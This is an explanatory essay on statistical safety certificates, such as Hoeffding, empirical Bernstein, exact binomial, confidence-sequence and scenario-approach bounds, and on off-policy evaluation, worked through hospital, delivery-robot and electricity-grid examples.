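# Safety guarantees computed from the actual dataset: how they work and whether they can support a decision to deploy

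## What it means to compute a guarantee from the data

A statistical safety certificate is a bound on a system's risk or value, computed from data, with a stated probability of being wrong. Such bounds matter most where nobody can simply try the system out. Suppose that over the past year a hospital gave 600 patients its usual drug and 400 patients a new one, flipping a weighted coin to choose each patient's drug. Of the 400 patients on the new drug, 20 (5%) had a serious complication. Someone now proposes giving the new drug to everyone, which the hospital will accept only if the complication rate is at most 10%. It can adopt the proposal, reject it, or collect more records first.

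The observed 5% is well under the limit, but 400 patients are a sample, and the true rate may be higher. One way to allow for this is to calculate the largest error likely in any sample of 400, whatever the drug or hospital. Another is to calculate the likely error from these 400 records, using how much the outcomes vary, how many patients of each kind there are, and who is missing. The second kind of guarantee is often much tighter, but it can fail in ways that the first does not.

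### Logged decisions and held-back cases

In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that deals with sequences of decisions, a policy is a rule that maps each situation to an action or to probabilities of actions. The weighted coin is the behaviour policy, because it produced the records, and "new drug for everyone" is the target policy, the one the hospital wants to judge. Each patient here involves a single decision. If treatment involved many decisions, each patient's record would be a trajectory, which is a sequence of situations, actions and rewards. A trajectory's return is the sum of its rewards, usually with later rewards counting for less, and a policy's value is the average return it would earn. A cost is a reward with the sign reversed, so lower is better.

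Offline reinforcement learning means learning a policy only from logged decisions, without experimenting. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (Jiang and Xie, 2025) traces the need for it to settings such as clinical trials and online education, where patients or students are part of the environment. Accurate simulators of people are hard to build, and an algorithm that learns by trial and error makes its early errors on real people.

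Calibration instead starts from a trained model whose outputs need an error limit. The developer holds some labelled cases back from training and uses this calibration set to choose a threshold. In *Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets* (2021), for instance, the model outputs a set of possible answers, and changing the threshold makes all the sets larger or smaller. Larger sets have lower loss, and the developer uses the calibration cases to determine how large the sets must be to meet the error limit. The loss can record whether the set misses the right answer, or it can measure partial errors, such as the share of a patient's conditions that the set leaves out. Conformal prediction, the best-known calibration method, chooses its threshold by ranking the errors on the calibration cases.

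Three symbols have the same meaning throughout. The number of independent records behind a bound is n. For the hospital, n is 400, because only patients on the new drug bear directly on the proposed rule. The risk limit α (alpha) is the highest failure rate or average loss that the decision maker accepts, which is 0.10 here. The error probability δ (delta) is the chance, over the draw of the data, that the certificate is false, and 0.05 is a common choice. Notation varies in the literature. For example, *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) uses δ for the chance that a new case falls outside its predicted region, which is closer to α here.

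### A priori, a posteriori and instance-dependent bounds

Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, gives the hospital its simplest guarantee. In the form that Jiang and Xie use for error rates, the observed rate lies within √(ln(2/δ) / (2n)) of the true rate with probability at least 1 − δ. The n records must be independent draws from the population that the rate describes. For n = 400 and δ = 0.05, the margin is 0.068. This margin is an a priori bound because it depends only on n and δ and can be computed before anyone looks at the records. That makes it useful for planning. A hospital that expects a 5% complication rate can compute beforehand that it needs 738 patients on the new drug to bring the margin under 0.05. But the margin must also hold for a drug that harms about half of its patients, where outcomes vary most. Outcomes vary far less at a rate near 5%, and the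 formula does not narrow the margin to reflect this.

Adding the margin to the observed 5% gives an upper limit of 11.8%. This is already an a posteriori bound, since its value depends on the records, but it is crude because the data affect only its centre and not its width. In empirical Bernstein bounds, the width also depends on the observed spread of the data.

Control engineers make the same distinction in the scenario approach, which typically picks a design that meets its requirements in every recorded scenario and then bounds the probability that a new scenario will violate them. *Scenario theory for multi-criteria data-driven decision making* (Garatti, Manieri and colleagues, 2026) derives both kinds of bound. Its a priori guarantees hold whatever the data turn out to be. Its a posteriori certificates depend on an observed statistic that extends what the field calls complexity, which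 is roughly the number of scenarios that determined the design. A design determined by 3 scenarios out of 1,000 gets a lower risk bound than one determined by 60.

*Data-driven Decision Making with Probabilistic Guarantees (Part 1)* (2019) gives a practical reason to wait for the data before computing a guarantee. The sample size that an a priori guarantee requires grows with 1/α, which is impractical for a tiny α when each data point is a medical experiment or a NASA test that can take months. Scenario theory even allows a design to be certified with the same data that produced it, without a separate test set, as *Scenario Approach with Post-Design Certification of User-Specified Properties* (2026) emphasises. This reuse of the data depends on special theorems, and Hoeffding's inequality gives no such assurance when applied to a policy chosen because it looked good on the same records.

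A priori results in reinforcement learning are often further limited because they cover an algorithm's whole run and don't assess the current policy. Some bound the total shortfall from the best possible return, and others bound the number of episodes with a large shortfall. *Policy Certificates* (Dann, Li and colleagues, 2018) points out that neither kind identifies the bad episodes, which a doctor about to treat the next patient would want to know. The paper proposes that algorithms output a policy certificate before each episode, made up of an interval for the current policy's return and a bound on how far that return is from the best possible.

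An instance-dependent bound shrinks on easier problems. In *Instance-Dependent Confidence and Early Stopping for Reinforcement Learning*, Khamaru, Xia and colleagues (2022) distinguish this kind of bound from an a posteriori bound. They note that most earlier instance-dependent guarantees in reinforcement learning contain quantities that the user does not know.

A small example, adapted from Jiang and Xie, shows the difference. The hospital also wants to choose between two painkillers. Its records cover 980 patients on drug A, 70% of whom got relief, and 20 patients on drug B, 60% of whom did. Hoeffding's inequality, with δ = 0.05 split evenly between the drugs, puts A's true relief rate between 0.653 and 0.747 and B's between 0.269 and 0.931. A cautious rule picks the drug with the higher lower limit, which is A.

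How much worse than the better drug can the chosen one be? If both intervals are right, the chosen drug's true rate is at least its lower limit, and that is at least the lower limit of the better drug. So the shortfall is at most the better drug's true rate minus its own lower limit, and hence at most the full width of the better drug's interval. This bound adapts nicely. It is small whenever the better drug happens to be well recorded, however little anyone knows about the other. Yet the hospital cannot evaluate it. The width is 0.095 if A is better and 0.66 if B is, and which drug is better is the thing it does not know. What it can compute is the highest upper limit minus the lower limit of the chosen drug, 0.931 − 0.653, or about 0.28. That figure holds whichever drug is better. (If A is better the real shortfall is zero, but the records cannot establish that.)

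Sequential problems have the same difficulty on a larger scale. Yin and Wang (2021), in *Towards Instance-Optimal Offline Reinforcement Learning with Pessimism*, bound the shortfall of a learned policy by a sum over all steps, situations s and actions a. Up to constants and logarithms, the main terms are

d\*(s, a) · √( Var(s, a) / (n · d_b(s, a)) )

Here d\* is how often the optimal policy would reach that situation and action, d_b is how often the behaviour policy did, and Var measures how unpredictable the reward and the value of the next situation are. In a deterministic system Var is zero, so these terms vanish and the error falls like 1/n, much faster than the usual 1/√n. The bound explains very well why some problems are easy, but it is useless as a certificate because nobody who has only the dataset knows the optimal policy or its values.

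A bound can be called data-dependent even if it can't be computed from the dataset alone. *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (Jin, Yang and Wang, 2020) describes its bound this way, and each penalty in the bound comes from the dataset. But the final figure averages those penalties over the situations that the optimal policy would visit, and that policy is unknown.

A bound can be both instance-dependent and computable. Khamaru and colleagues use part of the data to estimate a policy's values and the rest to bound the error of that estimate, and they stop sampling once the bound is small enough. In simulations, their method needed up to about a thousand times fewer samples than worst-case theory requires, though I would not assume the same reduction in a hospital.

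Unlike logged data, the simulations let the experimenters make the artificial problems easier, and every sample showed a reward and a next state for every situation.

### What "with probability 1 minus delta" refers to

The true complication rate of the new drug is a fixed number that the hospital does not know. The upper limit of 0.118 is either above or below that rate, and this kind of statistics assigns no probability to either case. The probability concerns which patients end up in the data, since another 400 patients from the same population could have given a different observed rate and limit. Hoeffding's inequality guarantees that the probability of drawing a sample whose interval misses the true rate is at most 5%.

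*A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) defines a procedure as controlling risk at levels α and δ if, with probability at least 1 − δ, the predictor it produces has risk at most α. Here α limits the risk to future patients. The guarantee can fail only if the calibration set, drawn from past patients, is unlucky, and δ limits the chance of that. With α = 0.10 and δ = 0.05, a true certificate still allows one patient in ten to be harmed. If the certificate is false, the risk is higher than that, and the records would not show it.

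The certificate therefore doesn't justify saying "we are 95% sure this drug is safe." The chance that a certified system exceeds its limit also depends on how many bad systems are submitted for certification, which δ doesn't measure.

Lowering δ widens the margin only moderately. Going from 0.05 to 0.001 makes a false certificate fifty times rarer on paper and widens the hospital's margin from 0.068 to 0.097. Halving the margin at a fixed δ takes four times as many patients. But δ accounts only for bad luck in sampling. If treatment was not actually assigned by coin flip, and doctors steered frailer patients away from the new drug, a certificate computed with δ = 0.05 can be wrong far more than 5% of the time, and lowering δ does not correct that bias.

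### Two senses of coverage

"Coverage" has two unrelated meanings in this literature. Data coverage is how well the dataset represents the situations the deployed system will meet and the actions it will choose. Interval coverage is how often an interval or prediction set contains the true value.

Jiang and Xie measure data coverage by dividing how often the target policy would take a given action in a given situation by how often that pair occurs in the data, then taking the largest ratio across all pairs. For "new drug for everyone" this ratio is 1/0.4, or 2.5. For "painkiller B for everyone" it is 50, and for a drug absent from the records it is infinite. The ratio is easy to find when each patient involves one decision, but generally can't be calculated when there are many, because the situations that a new policy would lead to depend on dynamics nobody has observed. When the target is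 the optimal policy, that policy is also unknown, as Steier (2025) observes in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, and practitioners have to use estimates instead.

Either kind of coverage can be good while the other is bad. The interval for painkiller B, from 0.269 to 0.931, rests on poor data coverage, but its interval coverage is good because it is wide enough to contain the true relief rate at least 97.5% of the time. The interval for painkiller A is narrow and has the same interval coverage. But if all 980 patients were adults, it may not contain the relief rate among children. That would not violate the guarantee, which would apply only to adults.

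### Valid, and tight enough to change a decision

Every certificate is judged on validity and tightness. It is valid if the bound holds with the stated probability under assumptions that are true of this dataset. It is tight if the bound is close enough to the true value to change what the decision maker does.

A valid bound is trivial to produce, since "the complication rate is at most 100%" is never false. Such a bound is vacuous, meaning that it rules nothing out. An algorithm could likewise satisfy the validity condition by always reporting the largest possible shortfall, so Dann and colleagues' definition of a good certificate also limits how large the certificates may be over time. In offline problems, the usual cause of a vacuous bound is poor data coverage. Steier gives an example in which a coverage ratio of 10,000 leaves the guarantee vacuous, even though the problem is simple enough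 to describe with five features. A vacuous guarantee means that the data cannot support a verdict on the policy, so it shouldn't be read as evidence against the policy.

Validity and tightness can rest on different assumptions. For one lower bound on a policy's value, Jiang and Xie show that validity requires only that the set of candidate value functions include the true one. Tightness requires a stronger condition on how that set behaves under the method's calculations. If only the stronger condition fails, the bound is still valid but may be too loose to use.

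Whether the interval is tight enough for the hospital depends on where it lies relative to α, which is 0.10. With 20 complications among 400 patients, Hoeffding's interval runs from 0 to 0.118. Because this interval contains α, the records justify neither adopting the drug nor finding it too dangerous, and the hospital should collect more records. With 72 complications among the 400 patients, the interval would start at 0.112, and the hospital would be right to refuse the drug. With 50 complications among 1,000 patients, it would end at 0.093, and the hospital could adopt the drug.

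But the conclusion drawn from the original 400 patients depends as much on the inequality as on the drug. An exact calculation for yes-or-no outcomes, using the same 20 complications and the same δ, gives an upper limit near 0.08. If the hospital had chosen that method before looking at the results, it could have adopted the rule without recruiting more patients.

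## Bounds on a failure rate or an average loss

The choice of inequality decided whether the records of the hospital's 400 patients justified the new drug. The differences between inequalities grow when failures are rare, as they usually are in safety testing. Suppose a company tests a delivery robot in 1,000 independent runs and 10 end in a collision, an observed failure rate of 1%. The company wants an upper bound on the true rate, with error probability δ = 0.05, and will deploy the robot if that bound is no higher than its risk limit α.

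For the same 1,000 runs, Hoeffding's inequality gives an upper limit of 4.9%, the empirical Bernstein bound gives 2.7%, and an exact binomial calculation gives 1.7%. All three limits are valid. If α is 3%, the company can deploy the robot under either of the last two limits but not under Hoeffding's. If α is 2%, only the exact calculation supports deployment.

### What each bound takes from the data

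For independent outcomes between 0 and 1, the one-sided form of Hoeffding's inequality uses only their number n and their average. With probability at least 1 − δ,

true average ≤ observed average + √( ln(1/δ) / (2n) )

The hospital's interval had ln(2/δ) here because it covered errors in both directions. The company cares only about underestimating the failure rate, so it can assign all of δ to that error. The margin for 1,000 runs is 3.9 percentage points.

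As with the hospital's drug, this margin allows for the most variable outcomes possible, although an average settles down faster when the outcomes seldom differ. For a yes-or-no outcome with failure rate p, the variance is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when half the runs fail and 0.0099 when 1% do. An older result, Bennett's inequality, uses the variance directly and has the margin

√( 2 · Var · ln(1/δ) / n ) + ln(1/δ) / (3n)

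If the company knew the variance was 0.0099, it could compute an upper limit of 1.9%. But the variance depends on the true failure rate, which the company is trying to find out.

Maurer and Pontil (2009), in *Empirical Bernstein Bounds and Sample Variance Penalization*, replace the unknown variance with the sample variance V, which anyone can compute from the outcomes. With probability at least 1 − δ,

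true average ≤ observed average + √( 2V ln(2/δ) / n ) + 7 ln(2/δ) / (3(n − 1))

This substitution loosens the bound. The sample variance may be too low by chance, so the proof first shows that the true standard deviation is unlikely to exceed the observed one by more than √(2 ln(1/δ) / (n − 1)). It then uses this larger standard deviation in Bennett's inequality. The bound on the standard deviation and Bennett's inequality must both hold, so each is allowed a failure probability of δ/2, and ln(1/δ) becomes ln(2/δ). The allowance for error in the standard deviation contributes 2 to the factor 7/3 in the last term, and Bennett's inequality contributes the remaining 1/3. For the robot, the variance term and the last term are each about 0.86 percentage points, which brings the limit to 2.7%.

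The exact bound, named after Clopper and Pearson, applies when every outcome is a plain success or failure. The number of failures k then has a binomial distribution, and the upper limit is the value of p that solves

Σ (from j = 0 to k) C(n, j) · p^j · (1 − p)^(n − j) = δ

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j runs out of n. In words, the limit is the failure rate at which 10 or fewer collisions in 1,000 runs would have a probability of exactly 5%. Any higher rate would make so good a result even less likely. Statistical software finds the answer in one step, as the 1 − δ quantile of a Beta distribution with parameters k + 1 and n − k. No variance appears in the formula, but none is needed, because the failure rate of a yes-or-no outcome also fixes its variance.

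The same binomial formula shows how much more cautious the other two bounds are than the company required. If the robot's true failure rate were 2.7%, the chance of seeing 10 or fewer collisions would be about 1 in 8,000. At 4.9%, the limit from Hoeffding's inequality, it would be about 1 in 100 billion, although the company had accepted a 5% chance of error. For yes-or-no outcomes and a fixed number of runs, the exact limit is never above Hoeffding's, so the only reason to use Hoeffding's is its simplicity.

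The difference remains at higher failure rates and much smaller values of δ. In *A Posteriori Probabilistic Bounds of Convex Scenario Programs with Validation Tests*, Shang and You (2019) calculate that 10 failures in 100 tests, with an error probability of one in a million, give a Hoeffding-type limit of 36.28% and an exact limit of 30.45%. They also note that the Hoeffding-type limit can exceed 100%, which the exact limit cannot.

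The exact bound is a natural choice for acceptance tests. *CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) applies it to control policies that a vendor supplies as a sealed program. The buyer runs the policy in a simulator and accepts it only if the upper limit on its failure rate is within the buyer's tolerance. A run counts as a failure if the policy misses its goal or exceeds its safety budget. Counting missed goals keeps a policy from looking safe by ending every run early. *CORE-RL* avoids intervals based on the normal distribution because they too often miss the true rate when it is close to 0 or 1. If there are no failures, the textbook version of that interval has zero width, so a single clean run would be enough to certify a failure rate of zero.

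The binomial formula also assumes that the runs are independent, which is easy to violate in practice. GS and colleagues reset the simulator to a fresh random state before every run. If the company instead drove its robot 20 times along each of 50 fixed routes, the 1,000 runs would contain much less information about new routes than the 1,000 independent runs the formula assumes.

### When Hoeffding is the tighter bound

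Many losses measure partial failure. A diagnostic model might list some of a patient's conditions and miss others, and its loss would be the share it missed. The Hoeffding and empirical Bernstein bounds cover such losses, but the binomial formula does not, because it requires each outcome to be either a success or a failure.

The observed variance matters most here, because two systems with the same average loss can have very different variances. Suppose the average loss over 1,000 patients is 0.30. If the model misses close to 30% of each patient's conditions, with a standard deviation of 0.05, the empirical Bernstein limit is 0.313 and the Hoeffding limit is 0.339. If the model instead misses every condition for 30% of patients and none for the others, the empirical Bernstein limit rises to 0.348, which is worse than the Hoeffding limit, still 0.339.

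Setting one margin against the other shows when this happens. Empirical Bernstein is at least as tight as Hoeffding exactly when

√( 2V ln(2/δ) / n ) ≤ √( ln(1/δ) / (2n) ) − 7 ln(2/δ) / (3(n − 1))

The left side cannot be negative. If the right side is, Hoeffding is tighter whatever the data look like, and at δ = 0.05 this is so for any sample of 51 or fewer. For larger samples, squaring both sides turns the condition into a ceiling on the observed variance:

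V ≤ ( n / (2 ln(2/δ)) ) · ( √( ln(1/δ) / (2n) ) − 7 ln(2/δ) / (3(n − 1)) )²

With 1,000 runs and δ = 0.05, the ceiling on the variance is 0.123, which for yes-or-no outcomes corresponds to a failure rate of about 14%. The robot's 1% failure rate is far below that. As the number of runs grows, the ceiling rises towards ln(1/δ) / (4 ln(2/δ)), which is 0.203, or a failure rate of about 28%. So for a system that fails between 28% and 72% of the time, Hoeffding's bound remains slightly tighter however many runs there are.

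Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, derives the same kind of ceiling with ln(2/δ) in both bounds. On that convention it rises to 0.25, the largest variance that an outcome between 0 and 1 can have. Kotte then translates the ceiling into a statement about risk limits, which is more useful to someone who has to choose a bound before seeing any data. At δ = 0.1, Hoeffding can certify something that empirical Bernstein cannot only if the risk limit is above 16.9%. For a stricter limit, choosing empirical Bernstein over Hoeffding can never lose a certificate. (Kotte's counts of certified language-model configurations reverse at looser limits, as the formula predicts.)

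If a loss can be as high as B, Hoeffding's margin grows by a factor of B. In the empirical Bernstein bound, only the last term always grows by that factor, while the variance term depends on how much the observed losses vary. The empirical Bernstein bound is therefore tighter for a loss that is usually small but could be very large, as long as n is large enough to keep the last term small.

### Certifying a rare failure rate

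If all 1,000 of the robot's runs had succeeded, the variance term would be zero, but the empirical Bernstein limit would still be 0.86%, because 7 ln(2/δ) / (3(n − 1)) does not depend on the outcomes. Any valid limit would have to be above zero, because a robot that collides on average once in 2,000 runs has a 61% chance of completing 1,000 runs without a collision, so a clean record cannot rule out a rate that low. But the exact limit for the same record is only 0.30%, so the empirical Bernstein limit is higher than necessary.

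With no failures, the binomial formula reduces to (1 − p)^n = δ. The number of clean runs needed to certify a risk limit α is therefore ln(δ) / ln(1 − α), rounded up. At δ = 0.05 this is very nearly 3/α. The table gives the number of clean runs that each bound requires.

| Risk limit α | Exact binomial | Empirical Bernstein | Hoeffding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 88 | 150 |
| 1% | 299 | 862 | 14,979 |
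| 0.1% | 2,995 | 8,609 | about 1.5 million |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 86,075 | about 150 million |

Certifying a failure rate of at most 1 in 10,000 at 95% confidence takes about 30,000 runs without a failure, even with the best bound. If each run lasts five minutes, that is about 2,500 hours of testing. Hoeffding's requirement grows with 1/α², which makes it impractical at this level. A single failure raises the exact requirement from about 30,000 runs to about 47,400. If the company has only a count of failures in ordinary runs, a better inequality can't lower the exact requirement, because the binomial calculation already uses that count exactly.

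A tester who controls a simulator can do better by making failures more common in the test. In *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026) first search for the starting conditions from which a control system tends to fail. They then start extra runs in that region and correct for this by weighting each failure by how likely its starting condition is in normal use, divided by how likely it was in the test. The average of these weights over all runs, counting runs without a failure as 0, estimates the failure rate in normal use. The exact binomial bound does not apply because weighted outcomes can take values other than 0 and 1, so Dietrich and colleagues extend the empirical Bernstein bound to cover them. They also draw a fixed share of the runs from normal conditions, which caps the weights.

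Dietrich and colleagues tried this on a simulated quadrotor with a true failure rate of about 1.37%. With a million runs and an error probability of one in a million, the weighted method gave an upper limit of 1.38%, and the exact binomial bound on ordinary runs gave 1.43%. The weighted method uses a more conservative inequality but gave the tighter limit because it had better data. They note that the gain shrinks when the search for the right region is inaccurate. The same kind of weighting can be used to judge a new policy from logged decisions, but there the tester has to accept whatever weights the log produces.

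### Looking at the results before testing ends

All the bounds so far assume that the company fixed the number of runs in advance, but testers rarely do this. They watch the results come in, stop early if the results look good, and ask for more runs if the first batch narrowly misses the required bound.

Suppose the company plans 29,956 runs to certify a failure rate of at most 1 in 10,000, and one run fails. It then extends the test to about 47,400 runs, where the exact limit for one failure is also 1 in 10,000, and will claim the certificate if no other run fails. Each calculation has an error probability of 5%, but the robot now has two chances to pass, so a robot whose true failure rate is just over the limit passes with probability 7.6%. Allowing one more extension, to about 63,000 runs with two failures, raises this to 9.4%. If the company is willing to keep extending the test indefinitely,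 the probability approaches 100% for a robot whose rate is only just over the limit.

The problem is well known from online experiments, where companies show two versions of a page to different visitors and monitor the difference continuously. Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2018), in *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences*, develop confidence sequences for this situation. A confidence sequence gives an interval after every observation, and with probability at least 1 − δ all of the intervals contain the true value. An ordinary method guarantees this probability only for the interval at a single sample size chosen beforehand. *Confidence Horizons* (2026) describes the difference as moving the words "for all t" inside the probability statement. Howard and colleagues show that the guarantee for all t is equivalent to requiring the interval to be valid at every stopping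 time, that is, under any rule the tester uses to decide when to stop.

Betting gives an intuitive way to construct such bounds. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020), in *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting*, set up a separate game for every possible value m of the true average. In each game, a bettor starts with one unit of money and bets against m, under rules that make the game fair if m is the truth. If the bettor becomes rich, m is probably not the truth. For an upper limit on a failure rate, the wealth after t runs is

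(1 + κ₁(m − X₁)) · (1 + κ₂(m − X₂)) · … · (1 + κₜ(m − Xₜ))

where X is 1 for a failure and 0 for a success. The stake κ may change from run to run, but the bettor must choose it before seeing the result of the run, and it must be small enough that wealth never falls below zero.

With m = 2% and a constant stake of κ = 0.51, every clean run increases the bettor's wealth by 1.02% and every collision halves it. If the true failure rate is 2%, the expected change per run is zero, and if it is higher, the bettor loses on average. By Ville's inequality (1939), the chance of ever reaching 1/δ times the starting wealth in such a game is at most δ. With δ = 0.05, the threshold is 20. After the robot's 990 clean runs and 10 collisions, the bettor's wealth is 1.0102^990 / 2^10 ≈ 22.6, so the company can rule out a failure rate of 2%. Against m = 1.5%, a bettor with the corresponding stake ends with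 only 2.6 units, so that rate remains possible. Repeating the test for every value of m gives an upper limit of 1.98% on the failure rate.

This is tighter than the empirical Bernstein limit of 2.7% and only a little looser than the exact limit of 1.7%. It is also valid no matter when the company stops, because Ville's inequality applies to the wealth at every moment of the game. But the example was favourable, since stakes of this size are ideal for a robot that fails in 1% of runs. A company that committed to these stakes could never get an upper limit below 1%, even if the robot never collided again.

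Adaptive stakes remove this restriction and make use of the observed variance. When past outcomes have varied little, a bettor can stake more without risking ruin, so wealth from betting against a wrong value of m grows faster. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas give several rules that set each stake from the outcomes so far. In their simulations, the resulting intervals were much tighter than those from Hoeffding or earlier empirical Bernstein bounds, for losses between 0 and 1 as well as for plain failures. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas also improve the empirical Bernstein bound. In large samples, their version is as narrow as a bound that uses the true variance, while Maurer and Pontil's remains slightly wider.

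Betting also doesn't require outcomes to be independent, only that each has the same expected value given everything that came before. The method extends to sampling without replacement, so an auditor can check a random part of a fixed file of cases to bound the error rate in the whole file. If the system itself changes, the company has to start a new game. For example, if engineers retrain the robot after a collision, the later runs come from a different robot.

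Being free to stop at any time makes the interval wider. Howard and colleagues give one confidence sequence that stays within twice the width of an ordinary large-sample interval while the sample grows by five orders of magnitude. A simpler formula of theirs, applied to outcomes between 0 and 1, gives a two-sided margin of 0.065 after 1,000 runs, compared with 0.043 for Hoeffding's bound with a fixed sample size. A company that is certain to carry out a fixed number of runs should use a fixed-sample bound. If there is any chance that someone will act on the results earlier or ask for more runs, it should use the wider bound, which remains valid whenever the runs stop.

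### Certificates from the data that produced the design

In every example so far, the system existed before the test began. The scenario approach, developed since the mid-2000s by Marco Campi, Simone Garatti and other control theorists, instead certifies a design using the same records that produced it. It does this by counting how many of those records determined the design.

In the simplest case, the data set a single number, such as an electricity company's generating capacity. The company sets capacity equal to the highest daily demand in 1,000 recorded days and wants to know the probability that demand on a new day will exceed it. If the days are independent draws from one population, each of the 1,001 days is equally likely to have the highest demand, so the chance that the new day exceeds capacity is 1 in 1,001 on average. The capacity depends only on the recorded day with the highest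 demand, so deleting the other 999 would not change it.

The company can also bound the risk for its particular 1,000 days. The probability that they lead to a capacity with a risk above p is (1 − p)^1000, and setting this equal to 0.05 gives p = 0.30%. The robot would get the same limit after 1,000 runs without a failure, although here the company used the same data to choose the capacity. More generally, if a problem is convex (roughly, it has no separate local optima) and at most d records can determine its solution, the a priori bound equals the exact binomial limit for d − 1 failures in n tests.

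Often nobody can say in advance how many records will matter, or the number known in advance is far too high. The a posteriori version, which its developers call "wait and judge", counts them afterwards. Wooding, Garatti and colleagues (2026), in *Scen-Opt*, set out the procedure and provide software for it. One first solves the design problem with all n records. Next one finds the smallest set of records that would produce the same solution and from which no further record can be dropped without changing it. The size of this set, k, is the design's complexity. Finally one solves

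(δ/n) · Σ (from m = k to n − 1) C(m, k) · t^(m − k) = C(n, k) · t^(n − k)

for t between 0 and 1. The upper limit on the risk is 1 − t, and it holds with probability at least 1 − δ whatever the distribution of the data. (This literature usually writes β for the error probability and sets it at 10⁻⁵ or 10⁻⁶.)

With 1,000 records and δ = 0.05, a design determined by 3 records has a risk of at most 1.1%. The limit is 2.2% for 10 records and 8.5% for 60. In effect, the remaining records are tests that the design passed, since it satisfies their requirements without having been shaped by them. Waiting to observe the count gives a looser limit, because the bound must then allow for every count that could have occurred. If the electricity company had not known beforehand that a single day would determine its capacity, its limit would have been 0.68% instead of 0.30%. An a posteriori bound is the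 tighter of the two only when the observed count is well below the highest possible one.

The method also requires the design rule to meet three conditions, which are listed in *Scenario Approach with Post-Design Certification of User-Specified Properties*. The order of the records must not matter, adding records that the current design already handles must leave it unchanged, and adding one that it does not handle must change it. A rule that picks the cheapest design meeting every recorded requirement satisfies all three. Training a neural network usually does not, because retraining with one more record shifts the parameters slightly even if the network already handled that record correctly. If every record is needed to reproduce the design, k equals n and the formula returns a limit of 100%.

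The same work extends the count to properties that the design did not account for. Suppose the electricity company later asks how often its spare capacity will fall below a safe reserve. It can take the days that determined the design, add the days on which the reserve would have been too small, and use the total to find the limit on the risk. With 3 determining days and 7 days with too little reserve, the total is 10, and the limit is again 2.2%.

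### A comparison on Spanish electricity demand

*Robustness certificates in data-driven non-convex optimization with additively-uncertain constraints* (Gallo, Zoggia and colleagues, 2026) compares both kinds of scenario bound, computed on real data, with the measured risk. The problem is to decide which of four power generators to run in each hour of a day, and at what output, to meet demand at the lowest cost. The scenarios are hourly demand records for 2,870 weekdays in mainland Spain between 2014 and 2024. A schedule fails on a new day if demand exceeds planned output in any hour.

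They solved the problem 12 times, once for each month together with the months before and after it. They used half of the days in each three-month window for the design and the other half to measure the actual risk. The error probability was one in a million.

The a priori bound is the same whatever the demand records contain. For each of the 24 hours, the recorded day with the highest demand sets the requirement, so at most 24 days can affect the design. With roughly 360 days in each design, the formula gives an upper limit of about 15%.

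One a posteriori bound uses the number of different days that hold those 24 hourly records. This number can be well below 24, because a single cold day can hold the record for several hours. Another a posteriori bound uses a closer estimate of the true complexity. This estimate can be lower still, because the generators' restrictions sometimes force them to produce more than the highest demand recorded for an hour, and that record then has no effect on the schedule.

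In all 12 cases the measured risk was below all three bounds, and the a priori bound was the loosest. The closer count of the complexity gave a tighter bound than the simple count of record-holding days in some months and the same bound in the others, and the difference between the counts was small. On a laptop, the simple count took 0.5 milliseconds on average, while the closer count took 4 hours and 33 minutes because it required removing recorded days one at a time and solving the whole scheduling problem again. Here the company would lose very little by using the simple count first and computing the closer one only if the first bound is slightly above its risk limit.

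Counting also reduced the amount of data needed. The a priori formula requires 533 days to guarantee a risk of at most 10% with the same error probability. Gallo and colleagues also collected days in stages and stopped as soon as the number of record-holding days was low enough, using thresholds that allow for the repeated checks. This never took more than 376 days in 100 trials. The bounds were still noticeably above the measured risk.

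The assumption that matters most to a grid operator is that future days will come from the same distribution as the design days, and the measured risk does not test it. The held-back days came from the same months and years as the design days, so they share the same weather patterns, prices and population. Gallo and colleagues used three-month windows because demand in January and demand in July do not come from one distribution. If demand rises next year, neither the count nor the measured risk will reflect it.

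A designer who has some extra data can combine counting and testing. Shang and You derive a limit that depends on both the number of determining records and the number of failures in a separate test. They tried it on a controller for the sideways motion of an aircraft. With a small test set, the limit depended mainly on the number of determining records and was much better than the exact binomial bound from the test alone. With a large test set, it depended mainly on the test results.

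These upper limits can justify accepting a design, but rejecting one as dangerous requires a lower limit on its risk, as it did for the hospital's drug. A binomial count of failures gives a lower limit by the same calculation in the other direction. The scenario approach can also give one, but only if, with probability one, a single set of records determines the design. Duplicate records can violate this condition. Wooding and colleagues leave the final judgement to the user, because their software can look for violations only in the data it receives, not in records that nobody has collected yet.

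## Lower bounds on a new policy's value from logged decisions

Unlike the delivery company, which could run its robot as often as it liked, a hospital judging a new treatment policy may have only the records of patients it treated under an old one. Off-policy evaluation estimates a policy's value from records that a different policy produced. To decide whether to deploy the new policy, the hospital needs a lower bound on its value, since an overestimate could lead it to adopt a harmful policy. If the return is 1 when a patient avoids serious complications and 0 otherwise, a value of at least 0.90 means a serious complication rate of at most 10%.

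### Reweighting the log

The basic method multiplies each logged return by its importance weight, averages the products over all n records, and subtracts a margin given by a concentration bound such as empirical Bernstein. In the drug trial, the coin assigned the new drug with probability 0.4 and the target policy always gives it, so every patient on the new drug has a weight of 1/0.4, or 2.5. Patients on the usual drug have a weight of 0 because the target policy never gives that drug. Of the 400 patients on the new drug, 380 avoided complications, so the weighted average is 380 × 2.5 / 1,000, or 0.95, which equals the success rate counted directly, 380/400.

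When treatment involves several decisions, a trajectory's weight is a product of ratios, one for each step:

w = [π(a₁|s₁) / π_b(a₁|s₁)] × … × [π(a_T|s_T) / π_b(a_T|s_T)]

Here π(a|s) is the probability that the target policy takes action a in situation s, π_b(a|s) is the same probability for the behaviour policy, and T is the number of steps. The chance of a trajectory also depends on how patients respond to treatment, but that part is the same under both policies and cancels. The weighted average is therefore right on average, even without a model of the illness. Chandak, Niekum and colleagues (2021) prove in *Universal Off-Policy Evaluation* that this holds even if the records leave out factors that affect the outcome, as long as the behaviour policy chose its actions with the recorded probabilities. The hospital must know those probabilities, and the behaviour policy must have had some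 chance of taking every action that the target policy might take.

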